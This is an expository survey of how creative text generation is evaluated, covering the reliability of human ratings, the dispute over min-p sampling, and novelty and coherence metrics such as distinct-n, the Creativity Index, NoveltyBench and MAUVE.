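The expectations aren't certain either. Readers who can't tell which story is human may still like one of them better, so the higher ratings for Davinci may have been correct. The expectation about model size is safer, and the ratings put all three pairs in the right order, but only one difference was significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that too little data wasn't the reason, because their tests had power close to 1 at the observed differences. That is hard to accept, since a test with so much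 power at the observed difference would have found it significant.

SPA seems to be more sensitive than ratings, but it produces an average degree of confidence, so it doesn't show how much better a system is. It also needs many different annotators who understand probability. The experiment didn't compare SPA with ordinary pairwise choices, so it doesn't show which is better.

### What readers overlook

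The human evaluation in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows how much readers can miss. The paper introduced min-p, a rule that keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In the earlier example about tying up a boat, the most probable token was "pier", at 0.60. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.06, so "post" (0.10) is kept and "moon" (0.05) is excluded. The threshold is higher when the model is more confident.

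Participants read stories that Llama 3 70B wrote with min-p, with top-p and with standard sampling, which discards no tokens. They rated quality and diversity from 1 to 10. One passage, written with standard sampling at a temperature of 3, included "water cascader down massive cavern, shaping stones sculptors dreamed to duplicate" and stopped in the middle of a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues report that readers gave it 7 or 8. (Participants rated stories in sets of three, so the mark must cover two other stories too.)

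One likely reason is haste. Participants took 25 to 30 minutes to read 54 short stories and answer the questions, or about half a minute per story. Another likely reason is generosity. The passage has the vocabulary and rhythm of a fantasy story, so a reader may take broken grammar for style. Similarly, the teachers who rated GPT-2 stories for Karpinska and colleagues said coherence was the hardest quality to judge, because they kept trying to work out what the author might have meant.

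The recruitment notice for the min-p study included the question "Is our new AI model better at Creative Writing?" Participants therefore knew that a machine had written the stories and which answer the researchers hoped for. The labels, Model A, B and C, hid the sampling methods, but min-p was Model C in every part of the survey. Anyone who guessed that C was the new model could favour it throughout, and any tendency to prefer the last of three options would help it too. The study didn't vary the labels or the notice, so the size of these effects is unknown.

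Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested one kind of order effect in an experiment with generated images. Asking for the chance that the first system was better, rather than the chance that the second was, did not significantly change the results. This concerns the wording of the question, not which text people read first. People in the same experiment were surprisingly certain after seeing only one image from each system, probably because they underestimated how much a system's output varies. The researchers recommend showing at least four examples.

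Some annotators use a language model to read the texts for them. Nguyen and colleagues hid an instruction among the stories. It told people to add a character's name to their worker ID and told AI models not to. Of 70 participants, 16 failed the check, and two of those had referred to themselves as language models in their written answers. The rejected submissions took 15 minutes on average. At least two of the 70 participants used a model, and more may have, because someone who edits a model's answer can delete such a remark, and someone who reads the instruction can add the name.

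### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in every setting, and that the difference was statistically significant. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the published data and disagreed.

They first found that a third of the scores were missing from the paper. Participants had also rated standard sampling, but the version that the reviewers read presented only min-p and top-p and didn't explain the omission. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores. The full results are below, with quality listed before diversity. "Strict" settings (top-p 0.1 and min-p 0.2) discard more tokens than "loose" settings (top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.05).

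| Settings | Temperature | Standard | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 7.55 / 7.08 | 5.96 / 2.40 | 7.06 / 5.83 |
| Strict | 2 | 7.76 / 7.66 | 5.43 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 6.91 |
| Strict | 3 | 6.75 / 7.04 | 5.75 / 2.25 | 7.74 / 7.60 |
| Loose | 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| Loose | 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| Loose | 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

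Min-p had a higher average than top-p in every row, but the reviewed paper omitted the baseline, which beat min-p on both measures in the first two rows.

The claim of significance came from a single test on all the ratings pooled. Its result depends heavily on the strict settings, where top-p was at a severe disadvantage. With *p* = 0.1, top-p usually keeps only one token, so it produces nearly the same story every time, and readers rated its diversity at about 2. Averaged over the whole table, min-p leads top-p by 1.78 points, and 90% of that lead comes from the strict rows. In the loose rows alone, the lead is 0.37 points.

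Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the loose settings, comparing min-p with each of the two other sampling methods on both measures at three temperatures. Five were significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests, only min-p's lead over standard sampling in quality at temperature 3 remained significant. The less strict Holm correction gives the same result.

This shows that the evidence for "consistently" was weak, but it doesn't show that the methods are equal, as the critics sometimes imply. Min-p had the highest average in all three loose rows, on both measures. If the methods were equally good and each row had a single winner, min-p would win all three by chance one time in 27.

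Both analyses have a more basic weakness. Every participant read the same three stories for each method and setting, all from the prompt "Write me a creative story?" The tests therefore measure how sure we can be of readers' opinions of those particular stories, not whether min-p would do as well on others. The scores for standard sampling give an idea of the problem, because the strict and loose settings don't affect that method. At temperature 1, its two sets of stories came from the same system, but they scored 7.55 and 7.96 for quality and 7.08 and 7.66 for diversity. Those gaps are about as large as most of min-p's leads in the loose rows. The study could have reduced this uncertainty by using many more prompts, but not by adding readers.

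The two sides also read the participants' comments differently. Nguyen and colleagues originally wrote that participants often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the comments by hand and found that more participants preferred standard sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p. Nguyen and colleagues' revised paper describes the comments as varied.

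### The second study and the reply

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding a new study to the paper. They used more experienced participants, longer reading times and less extreme top-p settings. They also replaced each set of three short samples with one complete story, and told readers to penalise incoherence.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the order of the sampling steps. The software in the first study discarded unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, which protects top-p from the worst effects of high temperatures. The new software applied the temperature first, which flattens the probabilities, so top-p keeps many poor tokens before reaching its probability threshold. Nguyen and colleagues say the original order explains why the first study found such small differences. It can't be the full explanation, because standard sampling discards no tokens and so isn't affected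 by the order, yet its quality score at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 to 1.0. The longer stories and stricter instructions may have contributed.

The new study found little difference between the methods at temperature 1, where quality scores ranged from 6.7 to 7.6. At temperature 2 with loose settings, min-p scored 6.0 for quality, while top-p and standard sampling scored below 1.4. At temperature 3 with strict settings, min-p scored 5.8 and the others about 1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that min-p keeps stories coherent at temperatures where other methods fail, and that the new study reinforces their findings.

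Schaeffer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Min-p wins clearly only at settings where its own scores are lower than at gentler ones, so a writer who wants the best story has no reason to use the settings where it wins. Each method's best result supports their conclusion. Min-p's top quality score was 7.57 and standard sampling's was 7.43, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.26.

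On this evidence, someone who has to use a high temperature should choose min-p, and the critics accept that it may help there. But the usual reason for using a high temperature is to get more varied writing, and the main evidence for that benefit is a disputed diversity score. The paper reports a score of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2 with loose settings, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data, which is lower than the 6.63 min-p scored at temperature 1.

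It is also unclear what "diversity" meant in the second study. Participants in the first study judged how different three stories felt from one another, on a scale from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", but in the second they had only one story per setting. Stories with a quality score near 1 also scored near 1 for diversity, although random nonsense is about as varied as text can be, so readers were probably marking down bad writing twice. With only one story per setting, the second study also provides even less evidence than the first about how min-p performs on average.

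The critics challenged the paper's other evidence too. They found that the sampling methods performed about equally well on a set of school mathematics problems when each received the same amount of tuning. In one version of the test, min-p was ahead on two of 12 models. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, explaining that their search had returned many false matches.

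In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) objects that the authors changed the paper after peer review had ended, so no reviewer checked the new material. The authors acknowledged some changes in a public comment that he considers incomplete. Schaeffer (2026) writes that the paper's central claims remained unchanged after two meetings, and that the conference's chairs advised the critics to post their own comment. In the revised paper, the authors thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions and still report a clear human preference for min-p.

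### Repeating human evaluations

The min-p errors were found because the study's data were public. Most evaluations are never inspected this way, and the other way to find out whether a result holds is to repeat the study.

Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task with new crowd workers on three days, and the ratings changed enough to alter the conclusion. They also repeated the teachers' task with three certified teachers from a freelance website, who, like the first teachers, rated the human stories higher for coherence, relevance and likability. This is only one repeat, but it suggests that replacing a small group of careful readers may change the results less than replacing a large group of hurried ones.

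ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations, does this more systematically. The laboratories follow a common procedure with help from the original authors, and often repeat only part of a study. In *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), for example, annotators ranked three explanations of a fact-check for each of 40 inputs, by coverage alone. The results feed into a series of shared exercises that began in 2021. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers the fifth round.

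Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) report that preparing to repeat one coordinated set of experiments revealed flaws in every experiment selected. In some cases, the code gave people the wrong systems' outputs to judge. In others, researchers had excluded participants or answers without a rule fixed in advance, or had published numbers that didn't match their data. The organisers had looked for studies with enough detail to repeat and authors willing to help, so the average published evaluation may well be worse.

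## Can a formula measure novelty as readers see it?

Novelty formulas measure how much a text differs from other texts. Readers also expect a new phrase or idea to make sense in context, which most of the formulas don't measure. A formula can therefore give the higher score to a continuation with rarer wording when readers would call the other one more original.

### Three meanings of novelty

Suppose a system continues Ruth's story ten times, and in every continuation she reads letters aloud to the lake. If nobody has written such a scene before, each continuation has high corpus novelty. But the set has almost no diversity, because diversity is how much a system's outputs for the same prompt differ. Perceived novelty depends on what the reader has already seen. Someone who reads one continuation may find it original, while someone who reads all ten will soon tire of the idea.

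In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) put the difference between diversity and novelty into formulas. Let *d*(*y*, *y*′) be any measure of how different two texts are. Then

diversity = the average of *d*(*y*, *y*′) over pairs of outputs for the same prompt

novelty = the average, over outputs *y*, of the smallest *d*(*y*, *r*) among a set of reference texts *r*

The novelty formula compares a passage with its nearest reference because a passage copied from one novel isn't new, even if it resembles no other. The choice of references matters just as much. Chen and colleagues use ordinary outputs from the same model, so their score measures how far a method moves the model from its usual output. A plot borrowed from a famous book would score well if the model didn't normally use it.

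In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored 17 models on eight creative tasks. The novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the other scores. They think this is because each task defines novelty differently.

### Counting repeated words

The simplest measure of diversity, distinct-*n*, is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, the sentence "She rowed to the pier and she rowed to the dock" has 11 words and so 10 pairs of neighbouring words, or 2-grams. "She rowed", "rowed to" and "to the" each occur twice, so there are 7 different pairs and distinct-2 is 0.70.

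Shuffling the same words can give "Dock the she pier to rowed and the to she rowed." All 10 pairs are now different, so distinct-2 rises to 1.00, the highest possible score. The shuffled version scores higher because the formula measures only repetition. Longer texts also tend to score lower, since common pairs such as "to the" recur. An adjusted version divides by the number of different n-grams expected by chance in a text of that length, but it still doesn't detect nonsense.

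Self-BLEU compares a system's outputs with one another. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams, usually of one to four words, also occur in some reference texts, with a penalty for very short texts. For *N* outputs,

Self-BLEU = (1/*N*) Σᵢ BLEU(*y*ᵢ, with all the other outputs as references)

Self-BLEU is higher when outputs share more wording, so a lower score indicates more diversity. Ten outputs of random words would get a very low score.

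These counts are still useful for finding habits that don't show up in a single story. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected very short stories from 60 people and 60 language models, each based on three given words. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. One of Huot and colleagues' annotators complained about this kind of repetition.

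### Searching earlier text

Measuring corpus novelty requires searching other people's writing. The best-known score of this kind is the Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). It starts with *L*-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that aren't part of any run of *L* or more words that also appears in the corpus.

Suppose the longest matches in the corpus for the nine-word sentence "Most of the letters were addressed to the lake" are "most of the letters were addressed to" (seven words) and "addressed to the lake" (four words). At *L* = 4, the two matches cover the whole sentence, so its uniqueness is 0. At *L* = 5, 6 or 7, only the longer match counts, which leaves "the lake" uncovered, so uniqueness is 2/9, or 0.22. At *L* = 8, nothing matches, so uniqueness is 1. The Creativity Index combines these values over a range of *L*. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of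 Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) computed it with an n-gram search engine and a corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used a related measure that works one word at a time. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and then calculates

*P*(word) = (times the run occurs followed by this word) / (times the run occurs)

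Suppose the longest known run before "lake" is "addressed to the". If that run occurs 50,000 times and "lake" follows it 10 times, *P* is 0.0002. The score for a whole expression is its perplexity, the geometric mean of 1/*P* over its words, which is high for rare sequences.

Both measures treat a paraphrase as new. If a model retells a published story in different words, almost none of the longer n-grams in the retelling will match the original.

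### Comparing meanings

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "By December she could walk it" and "The ice was thick enough to cross on foot before Christmas" share no words, but a good embedding model should give them similar lists.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the nearest passage in the model's training data:

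novelty(*y*) = the minimum, over passages *d*, of 1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))

Here φ is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In practice, the researchers retrieve the 100 passages closest to each output and compare them with the output again using a more precise method. They then divide the similarity by the median for comparable human writing from outside the training data. A result above 1 means the output is closer to the training data than comparable human writing usually is.

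Ismayilzada and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far each story lay from all the others written from the same three words. They also calculated a separate novelty score,

novelty = 2 |*D*(story) − *D*(all stories)|

where *D* is the average distance between the main words in a text. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference. A story whose words are unusually similar therefore gets the same score as one whose words are unusually varied, if both are equally far from the average.

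People then rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale. The researchers treated two graduate students with creative writing experience as experts. Greater distance from the other stories predicted higher ratings from these experts (a coefficient of 0.56) but lower ratings from members of the public (−0.32). The separate novelty score had no clear relationship with the experts' ratings (−0.03) and a negative one with the public's (−0.20).

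Experts rated human stories 1.25 points above the models' stories, while the public rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher. The human stories were also further apart from one another, and the analysis didn't take authorship into account. Distance may therefore have predicted the ratings largely because it separated human stories from machine-written ones, and each group could have preferred one kind for reasons other than novelty. Testing the relationship separately within each kind of story would help to show whether experts value novelty and other readers dislike it.

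### What professional writers found creative

Saakyan and colleagues examined novelty one expression at a time. In their main study, 50 of the 100 passages were extracts of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, wrote the other 50 from one-sentence summaries of the extracts. Both models' training data are public, so the researchers could measure corpus novelty against the text the models had learned from.

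They hired 26 professional writers, three for each passage, and paid them about $100 for every ten passages. For each highlighted expression, the writers judged whether it made sense by itself, whether it fit its context, and whether it was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. Separating sense from fit helps with cases like continuation B, where "on the evening ferry home" makes sense by itself but doesn't fit the context because the ferry has stopped running. The writers made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions, including those from a small follow-up study.

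The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each additional standard deviation of corpus novelty (on a logarithmic scale). But the probabilities stay low. In the fitted model, a typical writer has about a 3.6% chance of calling a human-written expression creative if its corpus novelty is average, 6.8% if it is one standard deviation above average, and 12.5% if it is two above.

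Only about 9% of the judgements on the quarter of expressions with the highest corpus novelty were "creative". For 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter, no writer chose "creative". GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", for example, is rare but didn't fit its context. But 25% of the expressions judged creative had below-average corpus novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance. It uses only common words, and its effect depends on the story around it.

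The 91% figure partly reflects how rare novelty was in this study. The writers called only 7% of the highlighted expressions novel, and even a good predictor of something that rare produces many false positives. Ordinary wording was less likely to be called novel, so the measure carries some information, but far too little to identify creative phrases by itself.

The writers also disagreed about which expressions were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report a free-marginal kappa of 0.78, equivalent to 89% raw agreement. But writers who each picked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time. Corrected for this chance agreement, kappa would be only about 0.15. The writers agreed that most expressions were ordinary but agreed much less about which were novel, so no formula could have matched every writer's judgements.

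The selection of expressions may have strengthened the relationship between writers' judgements and corpus novelty. The researchers asked writers directly about roughly half of the expressions, chosen because they contained word sequences missing from the corpus. Any other expression counted as novel only if a writer highlighted it without being asked. People probably overlook some good phrases when nobody points to them, and the phrases that nobody pointed to here tended to have familiar wording.

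### Rare wording and poor fit

In the models' passages, expressions with higher corpus novelty were less likely to fit their context. Each standard deviation increase in novelty multiplied the odds of fitting by 0.84 for OLMo and 0.62 for OLMo-2. In the human passages, novelty and fit were unrelated. One plausible explanation is that a published author uses a rare phrase on purpose, whereas a model sometimes produces one through an unlucky choice of token and has to continue from there.

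The contrast with human writing is well supported only for OLMo-2. OLMo's slope was significant, but the 95% interval for the difference between its slope and the human slope includes zero. The follow-up study used only five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models in 2025. Their slopes were also negative, but this could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers lacked access to the training data they needed to measure corpus novelty properly. The odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for these two models as for human writers.

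If this pattern holds for other models, corpus novelty is a risky way to choose between two machine-written continuations, because the one with the higher score has more phrases that might delight a reader but also more that don't belong.

### Predicting which text experts prefer

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether novelty scores could predict the winner of a pairwise comparison. They used 450 existing choices by expert writers. In each pair, a writer with graduate training and a language model had imitated the same famous author, and an expert chose the better imitation.

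The researchers calculated the difference in Creativity Index between the two texts. They also had GPT-5 list the novel expressions in each text, then divided the number of expressions by the number of words. Both scores predicted the experts' choices. A lead of one standard deviation multiplied a text's odds of being chosen by 1.66 for the Creativity Index and 1.88 for the GPT-5 score. In an otherwise even pair, that would raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% and 65%, respectively.

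The paper concludes that the judge model matched experts better than the Creativity Index did, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The table shows the odds ratios when each score is the only predictor and when both are in the same model, with 95% intervals calculated from the published coefficients. (The judge model's 1.88 comes from an analysis that also included its count of ill-fitting expressions. Without that count, the figure is 1.86.)

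| Score | Alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model's count of novel expressions | 1.86 (1.14 to 3.03) | 1.62 (0.91 to 2.86) |
| Creativity Index | 1.66 (1.03 to 2.69) | 1.30 (0.75 to 2.23) |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and when both scores are included, neither is clearly better than no score at all. The *p*-value of 0.010 given in the text for the judge model's count in the joint analysis would be strong evidence, but it is probably a misprint, because the interval in the paper's table includes "no effect" and implies a *p*-value of about 0.10. Another test of whether adding the judge model's count improves on the Creativity Index alone gave a *p*-value of 0.096. The Akaike information criterion, which compares how well models fit after a penalty for complexity, favoured the judge model's count by only 1.9 points, and statisticians usually treat a gap below 2 as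 negligible.

Every pair also contained one human text and one machine-written text, so the result doesn't show that either score works for comparing two systems. Saakyan and colleagues tested the judge model's count on 450 votes by members of the public in Chatbot Arena, where both texts came from language models. The odds ratio for novelty fell to 1.24 (*p* = 0.054). Novelty counts may work less well between two models, or these voters may have cared less about novelty than the experts did.

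### Can a judge model find the same expressions?

A judge model's count could predict preferences even if the model listed the wrong expressions, so Saakyan and colleagues checked the lists against the writers' annotations. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's expressions that the writers had also marked with the share of the writers' expressions that the model found.

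GPT-5 scored about 41 at picking out novel expressions, compared with 10 for picking at random. For expressions that didn't fit their context, it scored about 14, compared with 2 for picking at random. No other model, including Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did much better, and every score for ill-fitting expressions was below 20. Smaller models trained on part of the annotations did worse than the large ones.

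The researchers therefore warn against using judge models to find this kind of fault. A model with these weaknesses might score continuation B highly for the letters to the lake and fail to flag the ferry. However, the low score may partly reflect unreliable labels, since the writers themselves hardly agreed on which expressions didn't fit. They marked about 8% of expressions as not fitting, with a free-marginal kappa of 0.72, but by the same rough calculation as for novelty, a chance-corrected kappa would be only about 0.05.

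### One reader and 149 pairs

Davydov and colleagues report a much more encouraging result for their embedding measure. One person chose the "more novel or creative" answer in each of 149 pairs, and these choices matched the measure on 124 pairs (83%). If the pairs are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 76% to 88%.

The texts were answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each pair contained one answer from the base version of a small model, SmolLM2, and one from the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose these two versions because they expected them to have very different novelty scores. They hid which version wrote which answer and randomised the order.

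The main example is the question of what happens if you swallow gum. The basic model answered in one short sentence that it isn't harmful. The instruction-trained model warned of a blockage and added advice for people with health conditions. The metric rated the second answer as far more novel, and a reader might well agree, if only because it contains more. A rule that favoured longer answers, or one that always chose the instruction-trained model, might match the labeller about as often as the metric does. Reporting how often each rule did so would show how much the embeddings contribute.

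Another problem with the example is that the "novel" answer may be far from the training data partly because it is misleading. According to the benchmark, the gum passes through the digestive system. Davydov and colleagues recognise that nonsense counts as novel by their measure, and they kept only answers that an automatic check had marked as correct, but that check evidently lets some doubtful answers through.

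This experiment supports only the conclusion that, when two versions of a model write in clearly different ways, the metric usually picks the answer that one person found more novel. With a single labeller, it can't show whether other people would agree. It also can't show how the metric would perform on two stories by similar systems, where the differences would be smaller. The researchers say that their measure and human intuition may not agree for other models or subjects.

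### Counting answers that differ in substance

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used a more practical test of diversity in *NoveltyBench*. They put two answers in the same equivalence class if someone who had seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with identical plots and different character names are equivalent by this test, although the different names would raise distinct-*n*.

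They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers in this way and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same decision. To count the different answers in a set, the program takes them one at a time and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. An answer joins a class if it matches that member, and starts a new class if it matches none. The number of classes among *k* answers is called distinct_*k*, which is unrelated to distinct-*n* despite the similar name.

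A second score, utility_*k*, also takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability *p*, which the researchers set at 0.8. An answer equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing, and any other answer is worth its quality *u*ᵢ, from 1 to 10:

utility_*k* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σᵢ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ × (*u*ᵢ if answer *i* is new, otherwise 0)

Suppose a system gives three answers with qualities 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first. The sum is 8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6 = 11.84. Multiplying by 0.2/0.488 gives a utility of 4.9. If all three answers had been different, the utility would have been 7.5.

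Accounting for quality changed the ranking considerably. Among 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the smallest Llama 3.2 gave the highest number of different answers, an average of 6.7 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o. But its utility score was 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3, because many of its answers were poor.

The human evidence for these scores is 100 labelled pairs that the researchers kept out of the training data. The main text reports that the trained model classified 79% of them correctly, but an appendix gives 71%. Both give an F1 score of 0.811 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The 79% figure is probably right, because that F1 score is possible with 21 errors but not with 29.

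That accuracy is useful for a single decision, but the tenth answer in a set may need nine decisions, and a single false match puts it in the wrong class. Equivalence also isn't always transitive. If the first story resembles the second and the second resembles the third, the first and third may still be quite different, so the number of classes can depend on the order in which the program reads the stories. The labels also cover only whether two answers differ usefully, so ten different clichés would receive a perfect distinct_*k*. Zhang and colleagues took quality from a reward model, and nobody judged whether any answer was original.

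### Requiring sense as well as novelty

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness, and several metrics now try to measure both. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows why measuring both is necessary. It tests language models on the Divergent Association Task, in which people name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between the first seven valid words. None of the models scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database.

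Their alternative gives the model a cue word, such as "unity", and asks for ten words that differ from each other but are all related to the cue. To pass a test of appropriateness, a model's words must, on average, be significantly closer to their cues than random nouns are. Models that pass are then ranked by the distance between their words.

Every model passed, so the requirement didn't affect the ranking. It is also easy to meet, because with 539 cues a model could pass by being only slightly better than random nouns. After that, it gains nothing from being more appropriate. The researchers therefore recommend showing both scores on a chart. Smaller models tended to be more novel and larger ones more appropriate. The human data come from 11 people who supplied words for 70 of the cues. Their answers show roughly where human responses fall on the chart, but not whether readers would find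 one model's list more creative than another's.

Another approach combines originality and quality in a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either one is low. Suppose the shuffled sentence about the pier scores 1.0 for originality and 0.1 for quality. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Chen and colleagues use a version that combines quality, diversity and novelty. In their tests, a method that prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities had the highest average novelty, 3.67 out of 5, but the lowest quality, 2.35, and its combined score was 0.57. Their own method, which gives the model a different set of instructions for each answer, had slightly lower novelty but much better quality, and its combined score was 0.85.

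A harmonic mean is only as reliable as the scores it combines, and here a judge model supplied all three. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou and colleagues provide more human evidence for scores of this kind by comparing their judge models' judgements with annotations by trained researchers or experts. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on automatic scores, and suggest human studies to test how closely those scores match readers' judgements of novelty.

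## Do automatic scores track relevance and consistency?

Most automatic scores for relevance and consistency measure something that usually accompanies these qualities, such as shared vocabulary, a shared subject or predictable wording. The scores can rank systems correctly as long as what they measure occurs together with the quality itself. They give wrong results on texts like continuation B, which is relevant to its prompt but contradicts it.

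### Overlap and similarity

Scores such as BLEU, which measure word overlap with a reference text, are a poor test of both consistency and story quality. Adding "not" to "By December she could walk it" reverses the meaning but keeps all six original words.

Embeddings allow a continuation to be compared with the prompt instead, so no reference is needed. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured coherence as the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. A paragraph on the history of postage stamps should score lower than Ruth's trip to the post office, so the score carries information about relevance, but it carries much less about consistency. B's impossible ferry might even raise B's score, because the prompt also mentions a ferry, while "By December she could walk it" might lower the score because it names neither the lake nor the mail.

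### Why repetition looks coherent

A third kind of score asks how predictable the continuation is. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, used a separate language model to compute

coherence = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the continuation. The score is negative, and closer to zero counts as better. A sudden change of subject lowers it because the model doesn't expect the new words. A good surprise lowers it for the same reason.

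Repetition raises a text's average log-probability. Suppose a system writes "She rowed to the pier" ten times. The scoring model might give each word of the first copy a probability of 0.2, which has a logarithm of −1.61. Once the pattern is established, it might give each word of the other nine copies a probability of 0.95, which has a logarithm of −0.05. The average over all ten copies is −0.21. A varied continuation whose words all have a probability of 0.2 averages −1.61, so the repetitive text scores much higher.

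Su and Xu compared six ways of choosing tokens. On stories, the best coherence score, −0.34, went to greedy search, which always takes the most probable token, even though its output was almost nothing but repetition. Its diversity score, the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, was under 1%, while the other five methods got 86% or more. Greedy search also did well on the embedding score. Li, Holtzman and colleagues point out that repeating the same sentence is one way to avoid drifting off topic.

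### Comparing whole collections of text

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced, gives each system a single score by comparing a large sample of its texts with a large sample of human texts, rather than scoring each continuation separately. A program computes an embedding of every text, sorts the human and machine-written texts together into 500 clusters of similar embeddings, and calculates what share of each sample falls in each cluster. If a system writes mostly repetitive text, its texts concentrate in clusters that contain few human texts.

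Call the human shares *P* and the system's shares *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*Q*|*R*) = Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*R*), measures how badly a distribution *R* accounts for *Q*. Comparing *Q* with *P* directly can give an infinite value when one of them has an empty cluster, so MAUVE compares each with a mixture, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

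exp(−5 KL(*Q*|*R*)) and exp(−5 KL(*P*|*R*))

MAUVE is the area under a curve that compares the distributions of machine-generated and human text. Each point on the curve has two coordinates. The first falls when the system writes things people wouldn't, and the second falls when it fails to write things people would. The area equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose there were two clusters, with human texts split 50/50 between them and the system's texts split 90/10. At λ = ½ the mixture is split 70/30, and the point is (0.56, 0.65). Identical distributions would give (1, 1).

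MAUVE correctly gives repetitive text a low score. On web text from the largest GPT-2, greedy search, which often repeats itself, scored 0.02, compared with 0.88 for plain random sampling and 0.94 for top-p sampling. MAUVE scores also fell as texts grew longer, which is when GPT-2 starts to drift off topic.

Pillutla and colleagues ranked their GPT-2 settings by the Bradley–Terry strengths from their pairwise study and compared this order with MAUVE's. The rank correlation was 0.95 for which text seemed more human, 0.86 for which made more sense and 0.81 for which was more interesting. All the other metrics they tested correlated less strongly with the annotators' rankings on all three questions.

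But there were only eight settings, all of GPT-2. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.95 means that the two rankings are the same except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. A rough 95% interval around the 0.86 for sense runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. A much cruder metric, the Zipf coefficient, also did well. It describes how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest, so shuffling every word in a text leaves it unchanged. It still had a correlation of 0.83 with judgements of how human the text seemed and 0.69 with judgements of whether it made sense. Since a score that ignores word order did this well, the eight settings were not a demanding test of whether a metric can measure how much sense a text makes.

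There were no human judgements for stories. The researchers instead checked MAUVE against how easily a trained classifier could tell machine-written stories from human ones. The correlation was 0.89, barely above Self-BLEU's 0.86.

### When annotators preferred the lower-scoring method

A year later, two new decoding methods with confusingly similar names provided a harder test of automatic scores. Contrastive decoding, from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, favours tokens to which a large model gives a much higher probability than a small one does, because small models are more prone to faults such as repetition. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, the same cut-off that min-p later used.

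In the boat-tying example, this again rules out "moon" and leaves "pier" (0.60), "dock" (0.25) and "post" (0.10). If the small model gives "pier" 0.80, "dock" 0.10 and "post" 0.05, the differences in log-probability are −0.29, 0.92 and 0.69, so the method favours "dock".

Contrastive search needs only one model. It takes the five or six most probable tokens and gives each the score

0.4 × probability − 0.6 × greatest similarity to any earlier token

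where the similarity is between the model's internal representations of the tokens. A token that would repeat what is already there pays a penalty.

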